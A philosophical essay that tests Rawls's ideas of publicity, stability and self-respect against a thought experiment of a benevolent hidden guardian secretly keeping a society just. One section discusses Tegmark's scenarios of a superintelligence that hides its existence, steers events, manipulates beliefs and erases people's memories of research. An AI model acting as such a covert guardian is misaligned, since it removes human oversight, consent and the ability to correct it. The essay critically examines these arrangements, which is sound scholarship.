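# Stability for the Right Reasons and Self-Respect in Covertly Guided Societies

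## A just society with a hidden guardian

The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) held that a society is just only if its citizens know which principles govern it, know that their institutions meet those principles, and support the institutions for that reason. He also held that this shared knowledge supports citizens' self-respect, their sense that they and their plans are worth something.

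Ordinary societies make poor tests of these claims because people in just societies usually have some idea of what keeps their institutions just. A thought experiment can separate the justice of institutions from people's knowledge of what sustains it. Imagine a society whose institutions give each citizen what Rawls's principles require. The courts are fair, offices are open to talent, and the poorest do as well as any workable economy would let them. The citizens believe that they and their ancestors achieved this and that they maintain it themselves. They are partly wrong, because a powerful and benevolent agent, the hidden guardian, watches over the society and secretly intervenes when its justice would otherwise fail. No one knows, or will ever find out, that the guardian exists.

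The thought experiment assumes that the guardian never becomes a tyrant, never makes a serious mistake and never lets the secret out. With any real guardian, doubts about these assumptions would be the first objections, and perhaps sufficient ones. The thought experiment sets them aside so that if something is still wrong with the society, the fault is in the arrangement itself and not in the risk that it goes bad.

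### What Rawls means by a just society

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published 1971) takes as its subject the basic structure of society, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, considered as one system. Rawls starts there because its effects are "so profound and present from the start". People born into different positions can expect different lives, and nothing they have done explains the difference. Rawls admits that the concept is "somewhat vague", and a hidden guardian is a borderline case. A guardian that decides close elections has effects as deep as any court's, but it is not an institution that citizens could name, petition or reform. It is simplest to treat the guardian as outside the basic structure and acting on it, though a critic could fairly reply that this settles too much by definition.

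Rawls proposes two principles for the basic structure of society. The first gives every citizen the same claim to a full set of equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech, liberty of conscience and the vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls calls this last condition the difference principle. The first principle has priority, so a society may not trade basic liberties for wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* illustrates the difference principle with four imaginary economies. In one, everyone gets 10,000. In the other three, the poorest group gets 12,000, 30,000 and 20,000. The principle favors the economy whose poorest group gets 30,000, even though the richest group gets 150,000 there and would get 500,000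 in the economy whose poorest group gets 20,000.

Rawls's first principle requires that the political liberties have "fair value", which means that citizens with similar gifts and motivation should have the same chance to influence elections and hold office, whatever their social class. If the guardian tips an election, it exerts an influence that no citizen could match. The society arguably still satisfies the principle, since the requirement compares citizens with one another and the guardian outweighs them all equally. But making citizens equally powerless is an odd way to honor a right to influence elections. So we can assume only that the guarded society's laws, offices and distribution of goods match what the two principles require. Whether they came about in a way that also matches is part of the dispute.

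Rawls argues for his principles of justice mainly through the original position, an imaginary meeting at which representatives of the citizens choose principles for their society. A veil of ignorance keeps each representative from knowing the race, sex, class, talents or religion of the person they represent, so none can choose principles that favor that person. The representatives also don't know what that person wants from life, so they compare principles by the primary goods each would secure, meaning things that free and equal citizens need whatever their plans. Rawls lists basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers of offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Since justice in Rawls's theory includes securing the social bases of self-respect, a society is less just than it looks if a hidden guardian takes them away.

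A just society also needs people who are willing to live by its principles. Rawls defines a sense of justice as a strong and normally effective desire to act as the principles require, and he thinks that people who live under just institutions and benefit from them tend to acquire one. He calls a society well-ordered when everyone accepts the same principles and knows that the others do, and when the basic institutions generally satisfy those principles and people generally know it. The guarded society seems to meet most of these conditions. Its citizens lack only the knowledge of what keeps their institutions just, and Rawls distinguishes several levels of publicity that bear on whether they need it.

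### Why Rawls revised his theory

*A Theory of Justice* describes a well-ordered society in which everyone grows up learning to think about fairness in the same way and comes to see acting justly as part of their own good. By the time he wrote *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls saw a "serious problem" in this picture, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains. Free people who reason carefully still disagree about religion, morality and how to live. Each of them has what Rawls calls a comprehensive doctrine, an outlook that covers much of life and not only politics. He thought the disagreement was permanent because the questions are hard, people bring different experiences to them, and only oppressive state force could keep everyone in agreement. An account of stability that needs such deep agreement therefore does not describe a free society.

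In the later book, citizens need to share less. They agree on a political conception of justice, which concerns only the basic structure, and each supports it for moral reasons drawn from their own doctrine. Rawls calls this an overlapping consensus. A Catholic and an atheist, for example, can both defend religious freedom without agreeing on why it matters. Rawls also adds a test for the legitimate use of political power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citizens must be able to endorse the fundamental arrangements freely, not because others dominate them, manipulate them or keep them uninformed. A hidden guardian keeps all citizens uninformed, though perhaps only about itself.

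### Backstop, steering and shaping guardians

How bad the arrangement is, if it is bad at all, probably depends on what the guardian does all day.

A backstop guardian leaves citizens to govern themselves and acts only against disasters they could not survive. Suppose a virus that spreads like influenza and kills most of the people it infects is about to escape from a laboratory. The guardian makes a freezer fail the night before, the samples spoil, and a technician reports the failure. The guardian does nothing else, and the citizens go on passing laws, getting some of them wrong, and repairing the damage themselves.

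A steering guardian continually influences elections, appointments and information to keep institutions just. Suppose a party that plans to strip a religious minority of the vote is two points ahead in the last week of a campaign. The guardian moves a leaked memo to the top of a few hundred thousand news feeds, and the party narrowly loses. The memo is real, and officials count every ballot honestly. Commentators attribute the result to the voters' good sense, and the voters tend to believe this too.

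A shaping guardian directly changes citizens' beliefs and motives so that they want to act justly. In one region, for example, employers distrust applicants from a migrant community and throw away their applications. Arguments have not changed their minds. Over a year, the guardian removes the distrust a little each night as the employers sleep, until they read those applications like any others. If asked about the change, they would say they had matured a little.

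How severe each of these is depends on the test, though I think many readers would rank them from mild to severe in the order given.

Citizens correct injustice themselves under both the backstop guardian and the shaping guardian, and under the shaping guardian their desire to act justly is as strong as Rawls could wish. Under the steering guardian, the citizens' own sense of justice was too weak that week, and the minority would have lost the vote without help. Steering is therefore the worst of the three if the test is who corrects injustice, but shaping is the worst if the test is where the citizens' motives come from, because the guardian changed the employers' minds without giving them a reason. Shaping could even painlessly produce the moral uniformity that Rawls thought only oppression could maintain.

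The citizens also make a much more serious mistake if they are wrong about why they stopped disliking their neighbors than if they are wrong about how lucky their country has been.

The backstop guardian also fits Rawls's method better than the steering guardian does. Rawls mostly studies societies in which everyone acts justly and does their part. A backstop guardian could exist in such a society, since a virus can escape from a laboratory there as easily as anywhere else. A steering guardian would have almost nothing to do. If it had to intervene often, the citizens' sense of justice would be weaker than Rawls assumes.

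### The hidden guardian in writing on AI

A version of the case appears in speculation about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark 2017), a popular book on the future of AI, describes a range of possible outcomes. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn 2017), a summary written for the Future of Life Institute, lists twelve. One is the "protector god", a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI that maximizes human happiness only through interventions that preserve people's feeling of being in control of their own destiny. Tegmark suggests that this might come about if the builders of a superintelligence cede control to it, and it eventually hides and erases people's knowledge that it exists.

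His examples span the types. An AI of this kind, watching Europe before the Second World War, could have seen what Hitler intended and caused him to have a fatal stroke, which is a blunt kind of steering. It could avert an accidental nuclear war through an event that people would attribute to luck, as a backstop guardian would. It could also give people ideas for useful technologies in their dreams, which comes close to shaping but doesn't change their motives.

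Tegmark's scenario aims at happiness, whereas the Rawlsian case aims at justice. Its secrecy is also looser. "Many humans even doubt" the protector god's existence, which leaves room for others who believe in it. He points out that, to stay hidden, the protector god lets some preventable suffering happen, much as the British codebreakers of the Second World War in the film *The Imitation Game* act on only a fraction of the submarine attacks they know about. It also has to withhold technology that people could not plausibly have invented themselves.

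These losses matter for the difference principle. If an open guardian could share its technology and make the poorest much better off, the least advantaged bear part of the loss from secrecy. A defender of the guardian can avoid this problem by comparing the society with what human institutions could achieve unaided, but should openly acknowledge that this is a real concession.

Tegmark's related "Gatekeeper" scenario describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent another from being created, while interfering as little as necessary. It might spread ideas in praise of human self-determination, sabotage research and erase researchers' memories of their progress. Unlike a backstop guardian, the Gatekeeper would let humanity go extinct from other causes. But the scenario shows that an AI with a narrow purpose can still use very intrusive methods, so a backstop guardian has to be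 limited in both its purpose and its methods.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026), Rost finds that "no established literature" directly addresses a bounded governing role for a superintelligence. Rost then tests an open arrangement in which a constitution limits the system's authority to a specified domain, human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, and the role must be renewed periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to fulfill its mandate. Even so, the arrangement fails for structural reasons on at least four of six dimensions, and Rost argues that two of these failures call for new theory.

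One of these concerns public reason, Rawls's requirement that people justify the use of political power in terms their fellow citizens can accept. Citizens cannot assess a justification that exceeds human understanding. The other concerns domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defines as being exposed to someone's unchecked capacity to interfere, whether or not they use it. In Rost's view, both ideals assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds, and earlier extensions of Rawls, such as those to international justice, kept that assumption.

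The hidden guardian raises a partly different problem. It lacks Rost's safeguards by design, since nobody can suspend or renew a role that nobody knows about. But its reasons may be simple enough for any citizen to understand if told, such as "this party will take away the minority's vote." The obstacle here is secrecy, and it would be the same if the guardian were a committee of clever humans. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, another 2026 paper, comes closer to this point.

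That paper cites Rawls, among others, for the view that even an AI able to predict every response to its own deployment could legitimately steer an open society only within limits. On this view, people must be able to challenge consequential decisions through recognized procedures, and they cannot challenge a decision they have never heard of.

### A case Rawls did not discuss

Rawls never discussed a hidden guardian, so any verdict on one applies his theory to a new case. The closest he comes in *A Theory of Justice* is a footnote that rules out two deceptions. One is the Noble Lie in Plato's *Republic*, a myth meant to make citizens accept their places in the city. The other is the policy of the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who upholds a religion he does not believe in because he thinks the social order needs it. Rawls attaches the footnote to his claim that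 the justification for a conception of justice must rest on "the conditions of our life as we know it".

Both deceptions give people false grounds for accepting a social order. A backstop or steering guardian need not do so, because its citizens can accept the two principles for good reasons and be mistaken only about what keeps their institutions in line with those principles. The footnote shows Rawls's attitude toward deception, but it does not settle this case.

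The guarded society lasts and stays just, but is it stable in the way Rawls cared about, through its citizens' moral support for their institutions? It might be closer to a modus vivendi, an arrangement that people keep only while it serves their interests, or to something for which Rawls had no name. Its citizens treat one another as equals and take pride in a just society that they believe is their own work. That belief is partly false, which raises the question of whether they lose any self-respect if they never find out.

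## Publicity and what citizens must be able to know

The citizens of the guarded society know the two principles, can check their courts and tax tables against them, and are largely right in believing that the institutions comply. They don't know about the guardian, and how much that matters depends on how much Rawls thinks citizens have to know.

### Rawls's three levels

In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls distinguishes three levels of publicity that a well-ordered society may achieve. At the first level, citizens mutually recognize the principles of justice and have public knowledge "(or reasonable belief)" that the basic structure satisfies them. At the second, they mutually recognize the general facts that the parties in the original position used to choose those principles. These facts are commonsense beliefs about people and how their institutions work, along with uncontroversial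 science. At the third, they mutually recognize the theory's complete justification and know it as fully as the philosophers who work on it do.

Rawls doesn't expect many citizens to carry reflection that far. He requires only that the full argument be available in the public culture to anyone who wants it, and in a footnote he admits to the fantasy that books like his are known there. Brian Kogelmann discusses this full publicity condition in his chapter *Putting the Philosopher in the Model* (2021).

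Mutual recognition requires people to know the same thing and to know that the others know it too. Suppose Ana and Ben share a well in a dry summer, and a rule allows each ten buckets a day. Both have read the rule, but each thinks the other hasn't. When Ben stops at ten buckets, Ana assumes he didn't need more that day, and she expects him to take fifteen on days when he needs them. She can't read his restraint as fairness toward her. Now suppose someone reads the rule aloud to both of them at the well. Each then knows that the other knows the rule, and each knows that the other is aware of this, so neither can pretend otherwise.

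The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) calls the first situation general knowledge and the second mutual knowledge, and quotes Rawls listing the same steps and ending with "and so on". (Game theorists call the weaker situation "mutual knowledge" and the unlimited one "common knowledge".) Kogelmann, in *Mutual Knowledge of Justice* (2021), argues that the main reason to want such knowledge is social unity, since people in a diverse society need to know what their fellow citizens believe about justice. Kogelmann also thinks it is very hard to produce, and calls the available mechanisms "deeply imperfect".

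People can have mutual knowledge only of what is true. The guarded citizens all believe that they alone keep their institutions just, each believes that the others believe this, and so on. Their belief has the structure of mutual knowledge, but it is partly false, so it isn't mutual knowledge.

### What fails under each guardian

The backstop guardian leaves the first level of publicity intact. Citizens accept the principles, know that others do too, and judge correctly from good evidence that their institutions comply. The third level is also nearly intact, because Rawls's argument for the two principles doesn't involve a guardian or depend on there not being one.

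The trouble is at the second level, because the guardian's work distorts what citizens believe about general facts, even though the existence of one particular guardian is hardly a general fact of the kind Rawls has in mind. When the freezer fails and the samples spoil, nobody learns that a virus was about to escape, so the laboratory doesn't fix its bad seals and the legislature doesn't tighten its light regulation. After a century of such interventions, citizens may believe that societies with free research seldom come close to destroying themselves, and they may be badly wrong. A large enough error could affect the choice of principles, since the parties in *A Theory of Justice* choose in light of true general beliefs. They could not ignore the fact, if it is one, that free societies with advanced biology rarely survive unaided.

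The steering guardian does more damage, starting at the first level, with what citizens know about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses littering to explain how people can check compliance with a duty in the aggregate. Clean streets suggest that most people don't litter, even if nobody can vouch for a given neighbor. But if someone secretly picks up the litter every night, clean streets are no longer evidence that most people don't litter.

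Elections give citizens similar evidence about each other's sense of justice. When the party that planned to strip the minority of the vote narrowly loses, members of the minority conclude that most other citizens would never do this to them. But the party was ahead until the leaked memo spread, and the memo may have turned voters against its leader without changing their view of the minority. So the minority's belief that everyone accepts the principles is false, and the society is not well-ordered by Rawls's definition. At the second level, citizens are also wrong about how their elections work.

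A society under the shaping guardian meets the first level of publicity surprisingly well. The employers who used to throw away migrants' applications now really accept fair equality of opportunity, and their neighbors correctly believe that they do. But Rawls adds that citizens must believe the general facts "for good reasons". The employers now correctly believe that migrants make good workers, but no reason or evidence led them to believe it.

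Citizens will also misread what they see around them. When prejudice fades in a just society, people naturally suppose that living under just institutions reduces it. Rawls supposes something similar, and his case for the two principles relies on it. If the guardian is responsible instead, the full justification available at the third level may rest on a false premise, and citizens who check that premise against their own experience will think it is true.

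### Whether reasonable belief is enough

According to an old legal maxim, justice must be seen to be done. In *Seeing Justice Done*, Kogelmann (2021) counts Rawls among those who extend this maxim to the distribution of goods. The guarded citizens see that justice is done, but they are mistaken about who brings it about.

Rawls's wording at the first level favors them. He requires citizens to know or reasonably believe *that* institutions satisfy the principles, and does not mention knowing *why* they do. Someone can know that a room is warm without knowing that the heat comes through the wall from the neighbors' apartment. Similarly, a citizen can compare the tax tables with the difference principle and reach a conclusion without relying on her beliefs about what keeps the institutions in order.

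Other beliefs do depend on those causes. She believes the country will still be just in ten years because, she thinks, the voters have always turned dangerous parties away. Her belief is true, but she infers it from a false premise, and philosophers usually deny that such a belief is knowledge. Her case is unusual because she isn't right by luck. The guardian would keep the country just whichever party ran. Even if she doesn't have knowledge, her belief is reasonable on her evidence, and Rawls allows for reasonable belief in his parenthesis.

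The parenthesis is therefore enough to secure the first level as far as institutions are concerned, provided they do satisfy the principles. It doesn't cover the minority's belief, under the steering guardian, that their fellow citizens accept the principles. That belief is reasonable but mistaken, and a society is well-ordered only if its members actually accept the principles.

### The fair value of the political liberties

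It is also doubtful, for reasons unrelated to secrecy, whether the institutions of a steered society satisfy the principles. The fair value of the political liberties depends only on how citizens compare with one another, so a guardian that outweighs them all equally might seem to leave it intact.

The purpose of the requirement counts against that reading. In his 1990 preface to the revised *Theory*, Rawls explains that the basic liberties, including the fair value of the political liberties, help citizens apply the principles of justice to the basic structure through their own sense of justice, and that their use of this sense should be "free, informed, and effective". Without the guardian's help, the minority would have lost its vote, so the citizens did not use their sense of justice effectively. They were also not informed about what decided the election.

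The preface also explains why Rawls prefers a property-owning democracy to a welfare state. A welfare state redistributes income to people who end up with too little, but can leave large fortunes and the influence they buy in place. A property-owning democracy spreads wealth, capital and education widely from the start, partly to stop a small part of society from controlling the economy "and indirectly political life itself". A steering guardian controls political life more directly than any rich family could.

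The guardian also doesn't outweigh all voters equally. Those who want what it wants have an ally that can rearrange a few hundred thousand news feeds, and their opponents don't. A Rawlsian would object to a newspaper owner having this much power over elections, even if the owner used it only for good causes.

Now suppose every voter learns that the guardian exists, and a notice under the memo explains that the guardian moved it to the top of the feed. Voters can now discount the memo. But the guardian still has far more influence over the result than any other participant, and nobody can vote it out. The society may still be unjust even though the guardian's influence is no longer secret.

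A constitutional court also overrules majorities and might well have struck down the law against the minority. But a court acts on the law after the vote, gives its reasons in public, and holds its power under a constitution that citizens can amend. A publicly announced guardian with a court's role and limits would no longer be steering elections.

This makes the backstop guardian a better test of secrecy. It leaves elections and appointments alone, so citizens keep the fair value of their political liberties, and it doesn't touch their motives. If its existence were public, people might worry that nothing stops so powerful an agent from doing more, but they would have little reason to object to its actions under Rawls's two principles. It would look like a biological security agency with a remarkable record. Most of what a Rawlsian could object to in the hidden version must therefore result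 from the secrecy, including small wrongs such as the blame that may fall on the technician who reported the broken freezer.

### Public principles and hidden means

A defender of the backstop guardian can argue that its secrecy is harmless to publicity because the principles are public, and so is the fact that institutions satisfy them. Only a means of upholding the principles is hidden, and every state hides some of its means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia, which would fail if the state announced the date but isn't unjust for that reason. It also discusses the Glomar response in US law, in which an authority refuses to confirm or deny a document's existence because either answer would reveal information the authority is entitled to protect.

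Citizens know that the police carry out surprise raids, and they can argue about when the police should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Glomar responses, provided that the public discusses the legitimate grounds for secrecy and procedural checks are in place. In the guarded society, by contrast, nobody has discussed the guardian's grounds, and nobody can check what it does.

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick defended secrecy of this deeper kind. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he held that an act that would otherwise be wrong can sometimes be right if done in secret, and that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He worried that ordinary people would misuse the permission if they knew about it. A hidden guardian acts on a similar view, but trusts only itself with the permission.

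Citizens could authorize a guardian without knowing that they have one by passing a law that lets any agent able to avert the society's extinction by stealth do so without reporting it. They would debate the law in public like any other but never learn whether it had applied. A law allowing this kind of backstop guardian might well pass. It is much harder to imagine a majority voting to let an unknown agent rearrange the news before elections, and if such a law passed, losing parties would have good reason to distrust every election result.

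The proposed law resembles a test from Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule the person acts on, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a weakness in this test, which is that Kant doesn't settle how general the maxim should be. For example, "Prevent extinction when citizens can't" is easily compatible with publicity, while "spoil the samples in the second freezer on Tuesday night" is not. The law is also limited as a defense of the guardian because citizens of the guarded society haven't passed anything like it, even if they would. They could bring a backstop guardian much closer to publicity by passing such a law.

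*A Theory of Justice* more directly challenges arrangements that depend on secrecy. Rawls excludes conceptions of justice that might work well if a few people or even everyone followed them, but only "so long as this fact were not widely known". Read literally, this doesn't exclude the guarded society, because its two principles can work when everyone knows that everyone follows them. But the same worry applies to the arrangement as a whole, which might not work if citizens found out about the guardian.

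If citizens learned of the guardian, they might be astonished but go on voting, paying taxes and correcting injustices as before. In that case justice never depended on the secret, and the guardian needs some other reason for keeping it, such as sparing people's pride. Or citizens might stop bothering, since the guardian would deal with any serious injustice anyway. The arrangement would then work only while people didn't know about it. Rawls excludes principles with this defect, but here the defect lies in what upholds the principles. Citizens seem likelier to stop bothering under a steering guardian, which does their own work for them, than under a backstop guardian, which does work they could not do.

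The footnote about the Noble Lie and the Grand Inquisitor is in the same passage, where Rawls argues that his principles need no support from theology or from another world that makes up for the inequalities of this one. A backstop guardian has little in common with the Noble Lie, because it gives citizens no false grounds for accepting their society.

The Grand Inquisitor is a greater problem for the defense. His religion serves, in Rawls's words, to "buttress a social system that could not otherwise survive". Rawls rules it out even though it is a means of supporting the system and not part of any principle of justice. So Rawls's ban can apply to hidden means.

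Still, the Inquisitor's system survives only because people believe something false, whereas the freezer would have failed whatever anyone believed. A steered society is closer to the Inquisitor's system, especially if its citizens accept election results only because they think the results are entirely their own doing.

### Illusion and delusion

Rawls hoped that a society with all three levels of publicity would be free of ideology, which he understands as Marx's "false consciousness". He divides it into illusions and delusions. In an illusion, surface appearances mislead people, as when they see the ordinary workings of a capitalist market and fail to notice the exploitation beneath. In a delusion, people accept false or unreasonable beliefs, or irrational and inhuman values, because they psychologically need them to take up their role in society and because its institutions would not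 work properly without them.

The steering guardian's citizens have something very like an illusion. They see free elections with honest counts, but they can't see what decides the close ones, so they are misled about who holds power. However, this illusion hides steering that protects a vulnerable minority, whereas the one in Marx's example hides exploitation.

The citizens may also have a delusion if they would stop doing their part once they learned the truth, because the institutions would then depend on their false belief that they govern themselves. But the citizens don't hold this belief out of need. They hold it because their evidence supports it, and the guardian controls some of that evidence. Rawls's definition doesn't quite fit a case in which the institutions depend on a belief and the citizens hold it.

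Under the backstop guardian, citizens could probably do everything they do now if they knew the truth. They have no delusion, only a modest illusion about how safe they have been. The employers under the shaping guardian are harder to classify. Their new attitude toward migrants is reasonable, but they are wrong about how they came by it, since they think they have matured a little. Someone who learned that a stranger had been altering her attitudes at night might reject the new ones, however good they were. If the employers would do the same, their fair treatment of migrants depends on a false belief about themselves, which comes close to a delusion in Rawls's sense.

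Rawls's remedy for ideology is freedom of thought and liberty of conscience, because rational inquiry tends over time, "if anything does, to expose illusions and delusions". He also expects people in a just society to have less need for false beliefs about it. In the guarded society, inquiry never exposes the guardian. Citizens are still free to investigate if the guardian leaves no traces for them to find. But if it has to erase a historian's notes or steer a curious journalist toward another story, it violates the liberties Rawls relies on, and the society no longer satisfies the first principle.

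Publicity also has what Rawls calls an educational role, because people who grow up in a well-ordered society form their idea of themselves as citizens largely from its public culture. A child in the guarded society learns at school that her people keep their country just, and she builds her idea of citizenship on that lesson. The lesson is roughly true if the guardian is only a backstop, though leaving out the guardian is a large omission. If the guardian steers, the lesson is false about some of the country's most important elections.

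### Cohen's objection and Williams's reply

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, denied that publicity is part of justice. *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* (Mandle, 2009) discusses the argument he gives in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). The parties in the original position choose rules for their common life, and to choose sensibly they must consider everything that matters, including efficiency, stability and whether people can understand the rules. They therefore arrive at good rules for regulating a society, all things considered, and Cohen thinks Rawls mistakes these for principles of justice.

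Cohen treats justice as one of the values that people weigh when they choose such rules. Distributive justice, for him, is a form of equality, and it fails when some people have less than others through bad luck. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rescuing Justice and Equality* explains, Cohen rejects both publicity and stability as requirements on principles of justice. On this view, a hidden guardian doesn't make a distribution less just by staying hidden. Citizens could still object that the secrecy is undemocratic or dishonest, and these objections might be decisive, but they would not be about distributive justice.

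Andrew Williams defended publicity in a 1998 article replying to Cohen, who thinks that the difference principle should guide personal choices as well as institutions. Suppose a gifted surgeon will work full time only for a very high salary. If she accepted less, there would be more for the poorest. Cohen wants a just society to have an ethos, a shared moral outlook, that discourages her from demanding so much. But he would let her earn more if her work is unusually burdensome, and he grants her a "personal prerogative" to pursue her own interests up to a reasonable limit.

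Johannsen, in *Cohen's Equivocal Attack on Rawls's Basic Structure Restriction*, sets out Williams's objection to these allowances. To find out whether the surgeon is doing her duty, other citizens would have to compare her job satisfaction with other people's. They would have to separate the effect of her job from everything else that affects her happiness, and allow for the fact that people often deceive themselves about how much they like their work. The limits of her prerogative may also depend on her history and circumstances, and even she could hardly be sure whether she is doing her duty.

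Williams concludes that such an ethos can't serve as a public standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a public standard's success must not depend on people's ignorance of it, and people must be able to find out what it demands of them and tell how far others comply.

A sufficiently powerful guardian could solve the surgeon's case by secretly finding out how much she dislikes night shifts and adjusting her pay to match. By Cohen's measure, its society might be more just than any society with public rules, although nobody in it could explain the surgeon's pay. Cohen thinks a well-informed stranger could in principle give people distributive justice without their understanding it, but Williams and Rawls think people must be able to use the principles of justice to judge their institutions and justify themselves to one another.

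Cohen thinks Williams asks too much. In Britain during the Second World War, everyone was expected to "do his bit", though nobody could have stated exactly how much sacrifice this required. Similarly, a husband might say his back hurts too much to do the dishes. His wife can't measure his pain or add up every burden each of them has borne, but it would be strange to conclude that justice has no bearing on how they share the housework. Paula Casal writes that justice in such cases requires "good-faith efforts, not omniscience".

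The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops the reply that standards should be public except where citizens' sacrifices are much smaller than the benefits. The husband gives up very little by doing the dishes, and the British accepted larger sacrifices for an enormous benefit. Where the sacrifice is large and the benefit is less decisive, a vague standard can be unfair. For example, a conscientious woman may take a grueling job because she can't tell that she is free to refuse it. People who make large sacrifices can also reasonably want assurance that others are not exploiting them.

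In *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives*, Lister (2019) explains why such assurance might be part of justice itself. He argues that reciprocity is part of social justice, understood as a relation between people, and not merely a way to keep a society stable. On this view, some, but not all, duties of justice depend on others doing their part.

Johannsen objects instead that Cohen uses "justice" in two senses. Cohen treats the difference principle as a rule for guiding personal choices, but when critics object that it is too demanding, he treats it as one value to balance against others. This makes the principle less demanding, but people often can't tell whether they have followed it, and Johannsen argues that it is therefore a poor guide.

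Some of the dispute may be about the word "justice". *Reflections on G. A. Cohen's Rhetorical Rescue* compares it with "truth", which philosophers discuss in a sense quite different from the one that matters in a police report. But there is also a substantive disagreement. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Rawls sees just institutions as what people need in order to respect one another as free and equal, not as devices for producing a fair pattern of goods. He also refuses to judge a distribution apart from the system that produced it. If that is right, we have to examine the guardian's part in distributing the guarded society's goods, as well as whether those goods are in the right hands.

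Even so, Williams's defense counts much less against the backstop guardian than against the steering guardian. His tests concern the standards citizens use to judge their own and each other's conduct. Citizens under a backstop guardian can know what justice demands of them and see how far others comply, but a steering guardian makes the evidence of compliance unreliable, just as clean streets are poor evidence that people don't litter if someone secretly collects the trash.

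The same is true of civic friendship, the good that citizens share when they uphold just institutions together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares citizens who can't see each other's compliance to an orchestra whose members can't hear each other play. A steering guardian is like a hidden musician who covers the players' worst mistakes, so that they hear an excellent performance and congratulate one another. If the guardian is only a backstop, the players perform every note themselves and the guardian just prevents a fire in the hall.

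## Stability as self-correction

The guarded society has recovered from every injustice that threatened it. For Rawls, this is not enough to make a society stable, because stability also depends on what causes the recovery.

### Equilibrium and the forces that restore it

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls borrows the concepts of equilibrium and stability from the general study of systems. A system is in equilibrium when its state will last indefinitely unless something outside disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if a disturbance triggers forces within the system that tend to restore it, "unless of course the outside shocks are too great", and unstable if those forces push the system further away. A marble at the bottom of a bowl and a marble balanced on an upturned bowl are both in equilibrium, but after a nudge the first rolls back and the second rolls off.

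Rawls is concerned with the stability of the basic structure of a well-ordered society, which he treats as a self-contained national community. After a disturbance, its institutions must become just again, but they can take a new form. Suppose a country pays for its schools out of local property taxes, which is fair enough while its towns are about equally rich. Then the mines close, and the mining towns can no longer afford good teachers. Keeping local funding would now be unjust. If citizens notice this and switch to national funding, they restore justice by changing an institution.

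Every society suffers disturbances, so Rawls calls a society stable in practice if its own forces can respond to normal disturbances by restoring justice within a reasonable time or keeping the society close to it. He thinks civil disobedience can help stabilize a nearly just democracy, but that citizens' shared sense of justice plays the fundamental role. He argues that no system of checks and balances works as "an invisible hand" that reliably guides politics to just outcomes, so citizens must to some degree want justice themselves.

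A steering guardian is almost exactly the invisible hand that Rawls thought no constitution could provide. With one, a country's laws might stay just even if its citizens cared much less about justice than he thought necessary, but the country would not be stable in his sense.

In *Why Political Liberalism?*, Weithman (2010) calls the stability Rawls wanted "inherent" and contrasts it with imposed stability. Thomas Hobbes thought people would keep to fair terms of cooperation only if a sovereign had the power to punish them. Such a sovereign might maintain a just society for centuries, but the terms of cooperation would not generate their own support. Weithman also distinguishes both kinds of stability from the mere survival of a state, since totalitarian states can last a long time too.

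### Is the guardian inside or outside the system?

If stability depends on forces within the system, we need to know whether the guardian is one of them. Either answer causes trouble for its defenders:

1. A society is inherently stable only if forces within its own system correct its departures from justice.
2. In the guarded society, the guardian makes some of the corrections.
3. The guardian is either outside the system or inside it.
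4. If it is outside, its corrections do not show that the society is inherently stable.
5. If it is inside, it is part of the basic structure, because it has lasting power over how the main institutions work.
6. The basic structure of a well-ordered society must be public.
7. Nobody knows about the guardian.

So the guardian's corrections either don't count as evidence of inherent stability or come from an institution that a well-ordered society cannot have.

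The conclusion about an outside guardian is weaker than it may look. If a padded cup survives a drop, its survival doesn't show whether the cup itself is strong or weak. Similarly, the citizens of a guarded society might be perfectly able to correct its injustices, even though the guardian always corrects them first.

A defender who puts the guardian inside the system can point out that the system also contains things that aren't institutions, such as citizens' habits and feelings, which nobody has to publish, but a guardian that decides elections is hardly a habit. The defender has a better case if the guardian is a committee of twelve citizens, all with a strong sense of justice, who secretly watch over elections. They belong to the national community, so Rawls's boundary puts them inside the system, and they are moved by a sense of justice, which is the force he relies on. However, he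 relies on a sense of justice that citizens share, and the twelve act in secret because they can't count on the others to have it. They also hold a power over the basic structure that no public law gives them.

Weithman gives a further reason why placing the guardian inside the basic structure doesn't help. Some societies build repressive prisons because their other institutions fail to win people's support. The prisons are part of the basic structure, but the stability they bring is still imposed. He therefore takes "the system" to mean the institutions that put the principles of distributive justice into effect and those that publicize and teach them. These institutions generate their own support largely by giving the people who live under them a sense of justice. On this reading, a guardian inside the basic structure could still only impose stability, even if Rawls accepted its secrecy.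 It could contribute to inherent stability only by helping the public institutions win people's support.

### Shocks that are too great

The words "unless of course the outside shocks are too great" allow for a backstop guardian, which deals only with such shocks. If a virus would kill most of a country's people, we can't judge their sense of justice by whether they could survive it unaided. Such a guardian does none of the work that Rawls assigns to citizens, and it may leave their society's inherent stability intact.

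This exception has limits. An asteroid is plainly an outside shock, but the virus in the example was about to escape from a laboratory that the society had licensed and inspected. If a society's normal way of working repeatedly brings it close to disaster, it is hard to blame outside shocks. A defender can reply that Rawls is asking whether institutions stay just, and that a faulty freezer is not an injustice. That seems right for honest accidents, but it is less convincing if the laboratory was unsafe because its owners had bribed the inspectors for years. The guardian would then be saving citizens from an injustice they had failed to correct.

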